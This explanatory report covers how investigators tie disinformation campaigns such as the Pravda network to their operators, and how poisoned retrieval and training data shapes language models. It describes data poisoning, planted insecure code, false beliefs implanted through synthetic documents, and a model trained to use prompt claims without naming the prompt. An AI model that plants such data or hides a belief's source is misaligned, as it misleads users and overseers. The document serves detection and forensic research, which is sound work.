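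A shared server address is weak evidence by itself, because hosting companies put many customers on one machine. It is weaker still for sites that use a content delivery network, a service that answers visitors from its own servers and hides the site's server. DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* reports that the Doppelgänger operation relies heavily on such services. VIGINUM found the French site's hidden address by testing all 255 addresses in a suspected range.

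Shared accounts and private software are harder to explain innocently. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) found the same Google AdSense code on fourteen news sites and the website of the Crimean company TigerWeb. The code identifies the account that collects the advertising money. The older and newer portals also loaded their articles through an identical internal interface. A matching page design would be much weaker evidence, because anyone can install a ready-made theme such as ColorMag, which one portal used in its redesign.

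The most direct evidence of ownership came from archived copies of the sites. VIGINUM found pages whose footers credited TigerWeb with "development and technical support", and others that gave an email address belonging to the company's head, Yevgeny Shevchenko. The operators later removed both the credit and the address.

Timing helped too. On one day in November 2018, somebody registered 30 of the portals within a few minutes. The French site's Telegram channel posted around the clock and never more than nine times an hour, which points to automation. Plenty of honest publishers automate their posts, so timing is better evidence when supposedly separate accounts act at nearly the same time. NewsGuard describes anonymous X accounts, most with little or no history, that posted false reports about Armenia's prime minister within minutes of one another. A training corpus often lacks publication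 times because a crawler records when it fetched a page, and the page may not show when it was published.

The order of copying shows where a text came from. Pravda pages name their sources, and DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers* counts 136,000 mentions of the Russian state news agency TASS and 99,000 of RIA Novosti, another state agency. But copying doesn't establish that the source controls the copier, or the reverse. TASS could be the source of a text on a hundred sites without running any of them.

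Translation errors can reveal copying across languages. One French Pravda article, taken from TASS, translated foreign minister Catherine Colonna's name as "the Column". If two sites printed that mistake, they probably copied the same translation or put the same original through the same software. VIGINUM used such errors more cautiously, as a sign that the operator spoke Russian.

Together these findings make a strong case that TigerWeb built and ran the network, but they don't establish who commissioned it. VIGINUM suggests that the company may work for an unidentified client. It also notes similarities with Inforos, a network that the US government attributes to Russian military intelligence. For example, both networks created few sites between late 2013 and late 2018. But VIGINUM doesn't claim a direct link, and it notes that Shevchenko's job at a Crimean state company for part of that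 period could also explain TigerWeb's pause.

### Agreement without coordination

If a hundred newspapers print the same wire story, their copies will cluster tightly by wording, gradient and date. But the newspapers usually credit the agency, and they have different owners and advertising accounts. Their other pages differ, whereas the sites in a campaign may match on many subjects. Even if an investigator rules out a campaign, the hundred copies are still one source and don't show that the claim has wide support.

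Witnesses can agree without coordinating because they saw the same event. People who saw a bridge collapse will all report the collapse, but in their own words, and they may disagree about the time or the number of cars. If they all misspell the engineer's name in the same way, they probably copied the spelling from somewhere.

The scripted Chinese articles that Waight and colleagues studied are harder to classify. Different newspapers openly printed the same text, as they would with a wire story. The articles count as coordinated because the government directed the coverage, but their wording may not show that.

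An automatic detector can easily flag documents as an attack when they merely agree. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector called TRACE on retrieval collections, the sets of documents a chatbot searches before it answers. An attacker plants several documents that all support one false answer. TRACE uses gradients to find the words in each retrieved document that most affect the model's output, and raises an alarm if the same words recur across documents.

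At a balanced setting, TRACE caught more than 80% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of ordinary questions. Chen and colleagues then tested it with three models on 17 questions for which at least three honest documents supported the correct answer. The false-alarm rate rose to 39% (20 of 51 trials), and in 16 of those 20 trials TRACE flagged the correct answer as the suspicious one. The sample is small, but we would expect this result from a method that looks only for agreement. The researchers accept that TRACE can't determine whether a consensus is benign or malicious, and present it as a first screen.

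### How often a flagged cluster is a campaign

Even an accurate detector gives many false alarms when campaigns are rare. Suppose a corpus yields 10,000 clusters, of which 100 (1%) are campaigns. A detector that catches 95% of campaigns and wrongly flags 1% of the other clusters would produce

- 95 correct flags, from the 100 campaigns;
- 99 false flags, from the 9,900 other clusters.

Only 95 of the 194 flagged clusters, or 49%, are campaigns. The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all clusters that are campaigns:

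| Share of clusters that are campaigns | Share of flagged clusters that are campaigns |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 10% | 91% |

Nobody knows what share of document clusters on the web come from coordinated campaigns. The share is probably higher among clusters about a war or a disputed product than among clusters in general, so a detector with a good record on one subject may do badly on another. At a base rate of 1%, the detector could flag only about one in 2,000 uncoordinated clusters if 95% of its flags were to be right.

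A second kind of evidence can help more than a slightly better detector. Suppose investigators can find a shared advertising account in 30% of campaigns but only 1% of other clusters. Finding one multiplies the odds by 30, which raises the probability that a flagged cluster is a campaign from 49% to 97%. Failing to find one lowers it only to 40%, because investigators wouldn't find one in most campaigns either.

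This calculation requires the two kinds of evidence to be independent once we know whether the cluster is a campaign. Advertising accounts and wording may be nearly independent in this sense, but similar wording and similar gradients are not. Near-copies have similar gradients whoever wrote them, so an investigator who multiplied both wording and gradients into the odds would count much of the same evidence twice.

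### Tracing poisoned training data

Computer-security researchers have studied a related problem, finding the training examples behind an attack after it has succeeded. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) clustered training examples by their effect on a model's weights. They then used unlearning, which takes less computation than retraining the model without a cluster, to identify and discard clean clusters until only the poisoned data remained. In tests of six attacks on image and malware classifiers, more than 98% of the examples the method identified were poisoned, and it found almost 97% of the poisoned examples.

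Shan and colleagues' method did much worse on language models that complete code. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 80,000 clean files plus, in most tests, 20 files planted to make the model suggest insecure code. Across eight attacks and three kinds of vulnerability, the method missed 17% to 89% of the planted files. Gao and colleagues think clustering failed because the attackers tried to make the planted code look harmless.

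Their own method, CodeTracer, doesn't use gradients. It has three steps:

1. A separate language model examines the bad completion and describes the unsafe behaviour in a form that ignores details such as variable names.
2. A search by code embeddings retrieves the 500 training files most similar to the completion.
3. The separate model reads each of these files and judges whether it has the same unsafe behaviour.

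CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the planted files in any test, and it still worked when the researchers increased the number of clean files to 8 million. After they removed the files it identified, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time, so the experiment also tested the combined effect of those files.

Even so, CodeTracer is subject to the base-rate problem. In one test it wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, an error rate of just 0.05%. Because only 20 files were planted, about two-thirds of the files it flagged were clean. An engineer who just wants to delete the flagged files can tolerate that, but it is a serious problem for anyone who plans to accuse their authors.

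CodeTracer would also be harder to apply to a belief. It is reasonable to suspect files that contain the same unsafe code, but an honest study and a paid post may make the same claim about a sweetener, and the third step would pick out both. And although the paper is framed around who planted the bug, its method identifies only files.

Tracing a contribution to a person or organisation is easier when the system already records who made it. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* presents FLForensics, a method for finding malicious participants when each participant keeps its own data and sends changes to a shared model. Web text has no comparable list of contributors.

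Retrieval collections are easier to search than training data because the operator can see which documents the chatbot used for an answer. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that its method, RAGForensics, missed less than 3.2% of planted texts and wrongly flagged less than 2.7% of clean ones. When Chen and colleagues reimplemented it with smaller language models, it detected between 85% and 99% of attacks. Unlike TRACE, RAGForensics needs someone to suspect an answer first.

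These methods don't transfer well to training data. When Gao and colleagues applied RAGOrigin, the retrieval method from *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), to their code model, RAGOrigin missed 46% to 94% of the planted files.

### When neither wording nor hosting matches

Paraphrasing can split a campaign's documents into separate groups at the second stage, whether the organiser rewords the articles or the developer has a language model rewrite them before training. An investigator can use embeddings to group documents by meaning instead, but this also includes documents from honest writers who make the same claim. An investigator who groups documents more loosely has to rely more on outside evidence to show that they belong to one campaign.

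A tool called Poison Fountain makes that evidence hard to find as well. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a service, run by its developer, that generates text and code with deliberate errors. Volunteers set up their own websites to pass this material to AI crawlers. Of 2,000 responses the researchers collected, 98% were unique. The pages can therefore differ in wording, address and owner even though one service generated them all.

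In this case, the evidence of common origin came from Reddit, where the developer posted instructions for website owners. The researchers used addresses disclosed there to find 564 documents in Common Crawl that came from Poison Fountain and from tools that trap crawlers in endless generated pages. Poison Fountain spreads assorted errors rather than one chosen claim, so it isn't a campaign in the sense used here. But an organiser could spread a single claim the same way, and might not announce it.

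### Claims that pass through reputable sites

A campaign's claim can also reach a model through people who have no connection to the organiser. In December 2023, a Wikipedia user added two Pravda articles as sources to a French page about a naval operation in the Red Sea. VIGINUM traced both articles to pro-Russian Telegram channels. If a model trained on that page, Wikipedia's hosting and ownership wouldn't point to the campaign. If the extraction software kept the text but dropped the links, the training copy wouldn't show the connection either.

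Such links are common. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* counted 1,907 of them on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. *Link by link* (2025), by the extremism and disinformation research organisation ISD, found links to Pravda articles on 919 sites outside the network. ISD reviewed one page from each of the 303 English-language sites. It judged that 81% of these pages, including ones from Politico and Forbes, treated the Pravda article as credible, and that 3% explained its connection to a Russian operation.

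These figures show how far the network's pages have spread, but a page can link to one of them without repeating a false claim. On Russian-language Wikipedia, which has almost half of the links, the citing pages are mainly biographies and accounts of domestic events and regional politics. An investigator has to compare the claim on each page with the Pravda article it cites.

The investigator should keep two lists: documents that the organiser controls, and documents that took the claim from them. Removing only the first list tests whether the belief depends on the campaign's own pages, while removing both tests whether it depends on the campaign at all. If the belief remains after the first removal but not the second, the pages that looked independent were passing on the campaign's claim. For a page like the one on Wikipedia, removing just the borrowed passage would be better, since deleting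 the whole page would also remove unrelated facts.

### When the training data is closed

Outsiders who can't search a model's training data can instead start with a known campaign and look for it in public web archives. For *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi, a specialist in training data, compiled 306 domains that earlier investigations had connected to the network and looked for them in Common Crawl releases from 2013 to 2024.

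This approach avoids much of the base-rate problem because investigators have already established common control. But it can find only campaigns that someone has exposed, and a search by domain misses copies on other sites, though also searching for the articles' text would catch some of them. As DFRLab cautions, a match in Common Crawl doesn't guarantee that a particular model trained on the page.

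## Looking for provenance in a model's activations

An investigator who has a model's weights but not its training data can't score documents. The remaining evidence is the model's answers and the activations it computes while producing them. If claims learned from a campaign produced different activations from claims learned from independent sources, the investigator could detect a campaign without finding any of its pages.

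### How a probe works

To train a linear probe, researchers start with texts whose property they know, such as true and false statements. They run each text through the model and record the activations of one layer, often at the last token. With a(x) for the activations on statement x, the probe computes

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(wᵀa(x) + b))

Training adjusts b and the list of numbers w until p(x) is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The model's own weights don't change. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on statements it wasn't trained on. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe on the twelfth layer of Llama 3 8B that separated unambiguous truths from lies with 94% accuracy.

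High accuracy shows that a simple classifier can extract the information from the activations. *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that this doesn't show that the model uses the information. A reliable probe for campaign claims would still be useful to an investigator, even if the information never affected an answer. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the information may be in another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

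### When two origins produce the same weights

Suppose a corpus contains 100 identical posts claiming that a sweetener is harmless. In one case the manufacturer published all 100. In the other, a hundred unconnected people each reposted something they had read. The text is the same in both cases, and the model trains on it in the same order. Each training step computes

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇ℓ(Bₜ, θₜ)

where Bₜ is the batch of text at step t and η sets the size of the step. Nothing in this formula depends on who published the text. If both runs start from the same weights, the first update is the same, which leaves the same weights for the second update, and so on to the end. The optimisers that developers really use also keep running averages of past gradients, but those averages depend on the same text.

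The two runs therefore end with identical weights, which give identical activations on every question. If the two cases are equally likely to begin with, neither probing the model nor asking it can identify the right one more than half the time, however large the model is. In practice, random variation in the hardware may make the two runs differ slightly, but that variation doesn't depend on who published the posts.

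A model might learn to recognise heavily copied text, but it couldn't distinguish one organiser's hundred posts from a hundred voluntary reposts. If the developer removes duplicates before training, the model trains on a single copy in both cases and can't learn how many there were.

A probe can recover an origin only if that origin affected the training text, its labels, or its timing. Differences in the text include the manufacturer's other posts elsewhere in the corpus. Labels include a site's name in the page header or a source tag the developer adds. Even then, the difference may be too small to affect the weights much, or later training may erase it.

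### Controls for a provenance probe

A probe can also predict origin accurately for the wrong reason. Suppose researchers collect equal numbers of campaign claims and independently sourced claims, and 80% of the campaign claims are false compared with 20% of the others. A perfect truth detector would then get 80% accuracy on origin without detecting origin at all. To rule this out, the researchers need true and false claims from both kinds of source:

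| Origin | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | A health ministry places accurate advice under local bylines | A manufacturer's posts deny a real side effect |
| Independent sources | Separate laboratories reach the same correct result | Several writers make the same mistake on their own |

With equal numbers in all four cells, the truth detector's accuracy on origin falls to 50%.

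This matters because most existing misinformation probes detect whether a statement is true. *Latent Fact-Checking* (Barcelos, Parraga et al., 2026) derived a "misinformation direction" from the average difference between a model's activations on true statements and on matching false ones. Even if this direction worked perfectly, it would flag the writers' honest mistake and miss the ministry's campaign. The direction did less well on AVERITEC, a dataset whose labels depend on outside evidence.

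Style can mislead a probe in the same way. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) examined probes that seemed to identify the type of reasoning a question required. The questions came from three datasets with different formats, and the paper concludes that the probes had detected the format. Its tests included training the same kind of probe to predict the dataset, and probing the activations after removing everything the format could predict.

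It is also useful to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the words. In *Probe, Don't Prompt* (2026), a probe for the source mentioned in a user's query worked best in the model's first layers, probably because the query contained the source's name. An investigator looking for provenance should therefore give the model every claim in the same neutral wording, such as "This sweetener is harmless", instead of the wording of the original pages. Otherwise the probe may be classifying the pages' style, which the investigator could do without the model.

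Familiarity is harder to control. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal signals mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge about a subject, and that false answers based on real associations resemble correct answers internally. A campaign repeats its claim many times, so a probe could separate campaign claims from others only because the model saw them more often in training. Researchers can reduce this by matching the number of training documents that make each claim.

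Researchers should also hold out whole topics from the probe's training data. If every campaign claim in that data concerned food, the probe might learn to detect food instead of campaigns. A stricter test would also hold out every campaign by certain organisers, because an investigator wants to detect campaigns that nobody has yet exposed.

No published probe for campaign origin appears to meet all these conditions. The closest experiments probe for other properties, such as whether a claim is true or when the model learned it.

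### Implanted beliefs as a stand-in for a campaign

Researchers need beliefs of known origin to test a provenance probe, and synthetic document finetuning can supply them. For each claim they implanted, Slocum and colleagues started with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim was true. A language model then planned, wrote and revised a range of news articles, textbooks and academic papers set in that world. The researchers mixed 40,000 of these documents, averaging about 500 tokens each, with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. The synthetic documents resemble a campaign because they appear to come from separate sources but one organiser directs them all.

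Besides testing the model's behaviour, the researchers checked whether it represented the implanted claim internally like genuine knowledge. They trained a truth probe on 200 general-knowledge statements, then applied it to pairs of statements, one with the implanted claim and one with the fact it replaced. For all but the most implausible claims, the probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false.

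Claims that the researchers had written only into the prompt usually passed this test too, so the truth probe couldn't reliably tell them from claims the model had learned. That difference in origin is much larger than the one between a campaign and independent sources.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, got a similar result with another technique. They trained a version of Qwen3 8B to accept any claim placed in a labelled part of its prompt. They then used the Jacobian lens to translate its middle-layer activations into words, and measured how strongly words like "false" and "wrong" appeared. In the trained model, these words were about as weak for a false claim in the prompt as they were in another model for a false claim it had learned from synthetic documents. They were much stronger in the original model when it had the same claim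 in its prompt.

Slocum and colleagues also built a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones into the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and collected 20 more facts that they didn't implant. They trained the probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of these 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated the process for each subject.

| Kind of implanted falsehood | Example | Did the stricter probe identify it as false? |
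|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | For two of the five claims |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Yes |

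The claims that escaped detection were the most plausible ones, which are also the kind that a competent campaign would promote.

The implanted true facts were a control. The model had learned them from the same kind of documents as the false ones, so a probe that only detected synthetic training would have misclassified them. When the researchers removed this control, the probe detected more of the falsehoods about earlier events, probably because it could now use traces of the synthetic training. Someone looking for provenance would want those traces, but they distinguish synthetic documents from ordinary pretraining data, which is easier than distinguishing a campaign's documents from those of a hundred honest writers.

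Part of the trace may have come from style. Slocum and colleagues found that the stricter probe responded to features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seemed. Their synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do. A campaign written in a flatter style might not leave the same trace.

### Recognising a suspicious document and believing it anyway

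Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama 3.3 70B to rate how machine-generated a sample of 40 training documents looked. It rated the documents on most subjects as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as copies that opened with a warning, but training on them still changed its beliefs. When every document began with a notice that someone had inserted it to make models believe something false, belief weakened only in the obvious errors. Making the people and institutions in the documents look more or less credible had little effect.

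A model can therefore recognise a doubtful source when asked about it and still learn the source's claim in training. The researchers couldn't determine whether the model failed to recognise the documents as synthetic during training, or recognised them but didn't discount them. In either case, detecting suspicion with a probe while the model processes a document provides little evidence about whether the resulting belief retains any trace of that suspicion.

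Training also made each model rate documents about its own implanted claim as more realistic than the original model had. For some plausible claims, the trained models rated these documents as more realistic than ordinary web pages. An investigator shouldn't rely on a suspect model to pick out a campaign's documents, because the campaign may already have affected its judgement. An earlier version of the model would be safer.

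### How the stand-in differs from a real campaign

The synthetic documents made up half the documents in a short final stage of training, after the model had already gone through post-training. A real campaign's pages are a tiny part of a pretraining corpus, appear alongside other views on the same subject, and are followed by post-training. Slocum and colleagues found that a false claim typically took hold with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, but this figure comes from the concentrated setting and can't be used to estimate how many pages a campaign would need.

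*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after training on a narrow subject. The researchers ran both versions on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in activations at the first few tokens. For a model trained on false claims about baking, this difference decoded into words such as "culinary". Adding it to the model's activations made the model bring up cake recipes when asked for a joke. An AI agent given such clues was more than thirty times as good at identifying specific details of the training as agents that could only chat with the model.

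This method would probably find little trace of a campaign in an ordinary model. Most of the trace disappeared when the researchers mixed pretraining text into the narrow data, and a campaign's pages always reach a model mixed with a great deal of other text. The method also requires a copy of the model from before it learned the claim, which doesn't exist when the pages are scattered throughout pretraining.

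Probes on narrowly trained models have the same weakness. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), researchers fine-tuned 20 models, each to hide one of five concepts. Linear probes could identify a model's concept from its activations, even on unrelated text. But each model had learned only one concept, so the probe had to identify what a whole model had been trained to do, whereas an investigator has to separate one belief from thousands of others in the same model.

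Training on synthetic documents after post-training can also damage a model's general sense of what is real, an effect that Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) call reality drift in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. In one set of experiments on Qwen3 14B, the model's average probability that the fictional Tyrell Corporation was real rose from 3% to 53%, although the documents weren't about it. The gap between a truth probe's scores for real and made-up entities shrank from 30 percentage points to about 10. When the scores shift for everything, a high score on an implanted claim is hard to interpret.

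To reduce the damage, Nutter and colleagues in effect trained on the documents before post-training. They trained the base model on the documents, recorded the change in its weights, and added that change to the finished assistant. The Tyrell figure was then 18%, and the probe's gap was about 19 points. They also found that a short marker at the start of each synthetic document removes most of the drift. Slocum and colleagues used such a marker, so their probe results are probably less distorted than one would expect from the figures for Qwen3.

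Implanted beliefs are therefore an easy test for a provenance probe. If a probe can't detect a claim's origin when half the training documents promote the claim, it will almost certainly fail on a diluted campaign. Success would be weaker evidence that the probe works on diluted campaigns, because it might depend on traces that dilution removes.

### Activations that encode when something was learned

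The timing of training leaves a trace in a model's activations, at least in small models. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, took question-and-answer pairs about 16,000 famous people and replaced the names with random strings, so that the model couldn't use information from its earlier training. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on one group after another. They then trained a probe to distinguish people in the first group from people in the last.

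The probe was right more than 90% of the time on people left out of its training. The test questions differed only in the random names, so the probe couldn't have relied on their style. The average activations for the six groups fell along a line in the order of training, and the line pointed in roughly the same direction in four separate runs. The effect also appeared in the Qwen2.5 models and in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

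The researchers checked whether the probe was detecting something simpler, such as the model's confidence. They selected training examples for the probe so that the early and late groups matched on six statistics of the activations, and separately on seven statistics of the model's predictions. At most token positions, accuracy fell no more than it did with a random selection of the same size. A provenance probe would need the same kind of check.

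The trace doesn't work like a date stamp, however. Training again on an old group moved its average to the most recent end of the line, and training longer on a group pushed it further in that direction. A heavily repeated claim could therefore look like a recent one. The amount of mixing also mattered greatly:

| How the model trained | Probe's accuracy, first group against last |
|---|---|
| On six groups in sequence | Over 90% |
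| On six groups in sequence, then 30 passes over all of them mixed together | About 63% |
| On all six groups mixed together from the start | 50% |

The last row is the closest experimental counterpart to the argument about identical texts. The researchers still knew which group each person belonged to, but nothing in the training depended on group membership, so the probe could do no better than chance.

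An accuracy of 63% is well above chance but would be of little use to an investigator. Suppose one claim in ten comes from a late burst of campaign posts, and the probe is equally accurate on early and late claims. At 90% accuracy, a claim that the probe flags as late has a 50% chance of coming from the burst. At 63% accuracy, the chance is only 16%.

Developers usually shuffle pretraining documents, so pages that a campaign published in one month would be scattered through the training run. Timing might help identify the campaign's pages when a developer updates a model by training it on newer data. Even then, honest news reports about the sweetener from the same period would leave the same trace as the manufacturer's posts.

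Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tried a harder version that is closer to a campaign. They put every person in both of two training stages and changed only which questions each stage contained. The probe could identify a question's stage only about 60% of the time, and further training on mixed data erased the signal. A campaign usually makes a new claim about something the model already knows from elsewhere, so its trace would probably be this weak or weaker.

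The researchers then fine-tuned a model to answer directly which of two stages a name came from, and it was right about 80% of the time on new names. A model can therefore be trained to report timing information in its activations.

### Information that the answer doesn't need

Training doesn't have to preserve information that makes no difference to a model's predictions. A small experiment by Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, illustrates this, although its subject is the internal steps behind an answer and not the training data behind a belief. Belay trained three small transformers, the type of network that language models use, on an arithmetic task with a hidden intermediate step:

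- add three numbers and keep the remainder on division by 16, which gives s;
- multiply s by 5, add a fourth number, and keep the remainder on division by 8, which gives the answer.

Two values of s that differ by 8 always lead to the same answer, so a model can solve the task without distinguishing them. All three transformers learned to answer perfectly from examples that never included s. Belay then trained probes for s at 20 combinations of layer and token position in one of the models, and none met the standard set in advance. The best accuracy was 23.8% for the exact value of s (chance is about 6%) and 45.5% for its remainder when divided by 8, the only part that affects the answer (chance is 12.5%).

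The first figure is about half of the second. We would expect this if the probes partly detected what the answer depends on and guessed between the two equivalent values. However, the two best scores may come from different positions. Belay presents this as a narrow negative result. It covers one model, a fixed set of positions and linear probes, so the missing information could be present in another form.

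In the same paper, Belay built models that had to pass through a recorded intermediate state, and used that state to adjust the wording of a short report. A detector recovered the state from the wording in all 512 test pairs. This built-in channel worked far better than searching for the information afterwards.

### When the source is in the prompt

A model can carry usable information about a source that is in its context. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters a one-sentence document and a factual question, such as the capital of France. After each answer, they asked the model whether the answer came from the document or its own knowledge. The model answered "Tokyo" and named the document as its source when the document gave Tokyo as the capital, but answered "Paris" and named its own knowledge when the document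 was about snow.

The researchers edited the model's cache to find out what these source reports depend on. The cache stores numbers, called keys and values, that the model computes for each token and uses when it processes later ones. The researchers made the edits after the model had answered but before asking it about the source, so the answer stayed the same.

| Edit to the cache | Source reports that changed |
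|---|---|
| Remove the document, or replace it with a different one | 0% |
| Copy in the question and answer from a run that used the other source | 100% |
| Shift the values for the question and answer along a "source direction" | 98.9% to 100% |
| Shift them by the same amount in a random direction | At most 1.1% |

In the first row, the model could quote the replacement document correctly, but its report about its source didn't change. This rules out the explanation that the model checks the document again when asked about its source. For the second row, the researchers chose pairs of runs with the same question and answer, one with a supporting document and one without. Copying the cache from one run to the other transferred the report too, even though the visible text stayed the same. The report must depend on a trace the model left while answering.

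The source direction in the third row is the average difference in the values between runs with a supporting document and runs with an irrelevant one. The researchers tested this only on the two smaller models. They fitted the direction on some kinds of fact, such as capitals and chemical symbols, and tested it on others, such as painters and inventors. A provenance probe needs this sort of held-out test. Copying only the parts of the keys and values along the fitted directions changed 97.9% of reports in one model and 100% in the other. Copying everything except those parts changed 1.1% and 0%.

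When the researchers applied the same direction while the model was answering, between 51% and 85% of answers switched from relying on the document to relying on memory, or the reverse, against the model's instructions. Random shifts usually switched fewer than 5% of answers, though in one case 24%.

These experiments explain how the reports arise, but they don't measure how often reports are right, because the researchers kept only runs in which the original answer and source report were the expected ones. They also couldn't determine whether the trace records that a document supported the answer or that the model used it. For example, if a document says that the capital is Paris and the model already knows this, the document supports the answer even if the model didn't use it. Accuracy can be poor even on simpler questions about sources in the prompt. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language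 Models* (2026) tested whether models could tell words they had generated from words they had been given. The 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 was right at least 94% of the time, while a smaller Gemma model did no better than chance in one version of the test.

The trace that Afendulev and colleagues found distinguishes a document in the prompt from what the model learned in training, but it doesn't distinguish one training source from another. The sweetener manufacturer's 400 posts and thirty independent laboratory studies all fall under "my own knowledge." No cache exists for those sources, because training software discards each document's activations after computing the update. Any link between the claim and its source must be in the weights.

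Training can also make a model less likely to say where a belief came from without removing the belief. When the original Qwen3 8B accepted a false claim from its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded a version of the model for using such claims without mentioning the prompt. That version cited the prompt less often, including on types of task it hadn't practised, even though the prompt still contained the claim.

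## Training a model to name the source of its answer

A developer can help a model learn where claims come from by writing each document's source into the training text. The model then learns to predict this source label along with the rest of the text. The identical-text argument no longer applies, because two copies of a post with different labels are different texts.

*Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2023) proposes that models should cite their training data. The cited text should support the answer, even if it didn't cause the model to give it. That is enough for a user checking a fact, but someone tracing a campaign has to know which documents caused the answer.

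### Citing individual documents

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, were the first to train a model to do this and measure how well it worked. Their method has two steps:

1. Continue a model's pretraining on documents that each contain a unique identifier.
2. Fine-tune the model on questions about half of the documents, with each answer followed by the identifier of the document that supports it.

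They then asked about the other half, so the model had to cite documents it had never practised citing.

The model was TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, and the corpus was 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each document mixed facts about two to four people, such as where one studied and where another worked. Each fact appeared in only one document. Each document's identifier joined the first three letters of each person's surname, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh".

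With the identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly. Its first-choice citation was right for 47.3% of those correct answers, while a random guess among 100,000 documents would almost never be right. Two conditions mattered:

- **Placement.** A single identifier at the start or end of a document produced poor citations. Khalifa and colleagues think an identifier at the end teaches the model to predict it from the whole document, whereas a question brings up only one fact. Repeating it after every sentence helped, but added about 80% more training text and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. A cheaper alternative was to put the identifier at the end and have the model recite the rest of the document before citing it.
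- **Variation.** The model needed several versions of each document, with the sentences in different orders. Copying facts into other documents improved the answers but not the citations. A campaign repeats its claim in much the same way.

Two results suggest that the model did not rely only on the surnames in the identifiers, which could have made the task too easy. When two questions were about people with the same surname, the model's top ten citations for them hardly overlapped, and it still scored 39.8% when the identifiers were random numbers.

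Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tested the idea on real text, using document titles as identifiers. Appending the title alone barely improved citations for most kinds of document. Citations improved more when they also generated practice material in which the model answered questions about a named document, or combined facts from several documents and cited each one. This material was about seven times as long as the original corpus. The table shows the percentage of correct citations for a model with 7 billion weights.

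| Source of the documents | No labelled pretraining | Title appended | Title and practice material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0 | 24.1 | 30.9 |
| Common Crawl | 5.9 | 8.9 | 29.3 |
| Scientific papers | 0.6 | 2.4 | 32.6 |
| Invented documents | 0.9 | 2.4 | 24.4 |

The Wikipedia row starts high because an article's title is usually the name of its subject, which is easy to guess. For Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a citation also counted as correct if the document supported the claim, even if the model had learned the claim elsewhere. The invented documents are the best evidence that a model can name the source it actually learned from, because it couldn't have learned their contents anywhere else.

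The model memorised labels much more easily than it learned to use them. After extra passes over the invented documents, it could name a document from its full text 75% of the time, up from 27%, but it correctly named the source of its own answers 6.0% of the time, down from 7.8%. With the practice material, the two rates were 95% and 54%.

Both studies restricted the model's output to identifiers that exist, so even a guess looks like a real citation. Huang and colleagues also merged near-duplicate documents so that each had a stable identifier. Merging a campaign's posts this way would discard the separate addresses that investigators need.

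### Tags for whole datasets

Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, label whole datasets instead of single documents, because developers usually audit or remove data one dataset at a time. Each dataset s has its own source tag, z_s, which is a single new token. The training software uses every example, consisting of a prompt x and a response y, in two modes:

- **Standard mode:** the model receives x and learns to produce y.
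- **Debug mode:** the model receives x with a special trigger token in front, and learns to produce y followed by z_s.

The loss for one example adds the two together:

L = −log p(y | x) − β log p(y, z_s | trigger, x)

Here β sets the weight given to debug mode. Ordinary users then get ordinary answers, and a developer who adds the trigger also gets a tag.

Mo and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B with five datasets. They first trained the models on TOFU (questions about invented authors), ChatDoctor (medical questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and BeaverTails (unsafe requests). In a later reinforcement learning stage, they trained the models on WMDP (multiple-choice questions about hazardous science). The table gives the percentage of test responses for which each method named the right dataset, averaged over the five datasets.

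| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 58.0 | 57.2 |
| Embeddings | 90.9 | 91.7 |
| Longest shared word sequence | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Separate classifier, 1 billion weights | 98.0 | 98.6 |
| The model's own tag | 95.9 | 95.7 |

The classifier didn't generate the response and received only its text, yet it identified the right dataset more often than the model did. A score of 96% therefore doesn't require information about what caused the answer. The practical advantage of the tags is that the developer doesn't have to run a second model.

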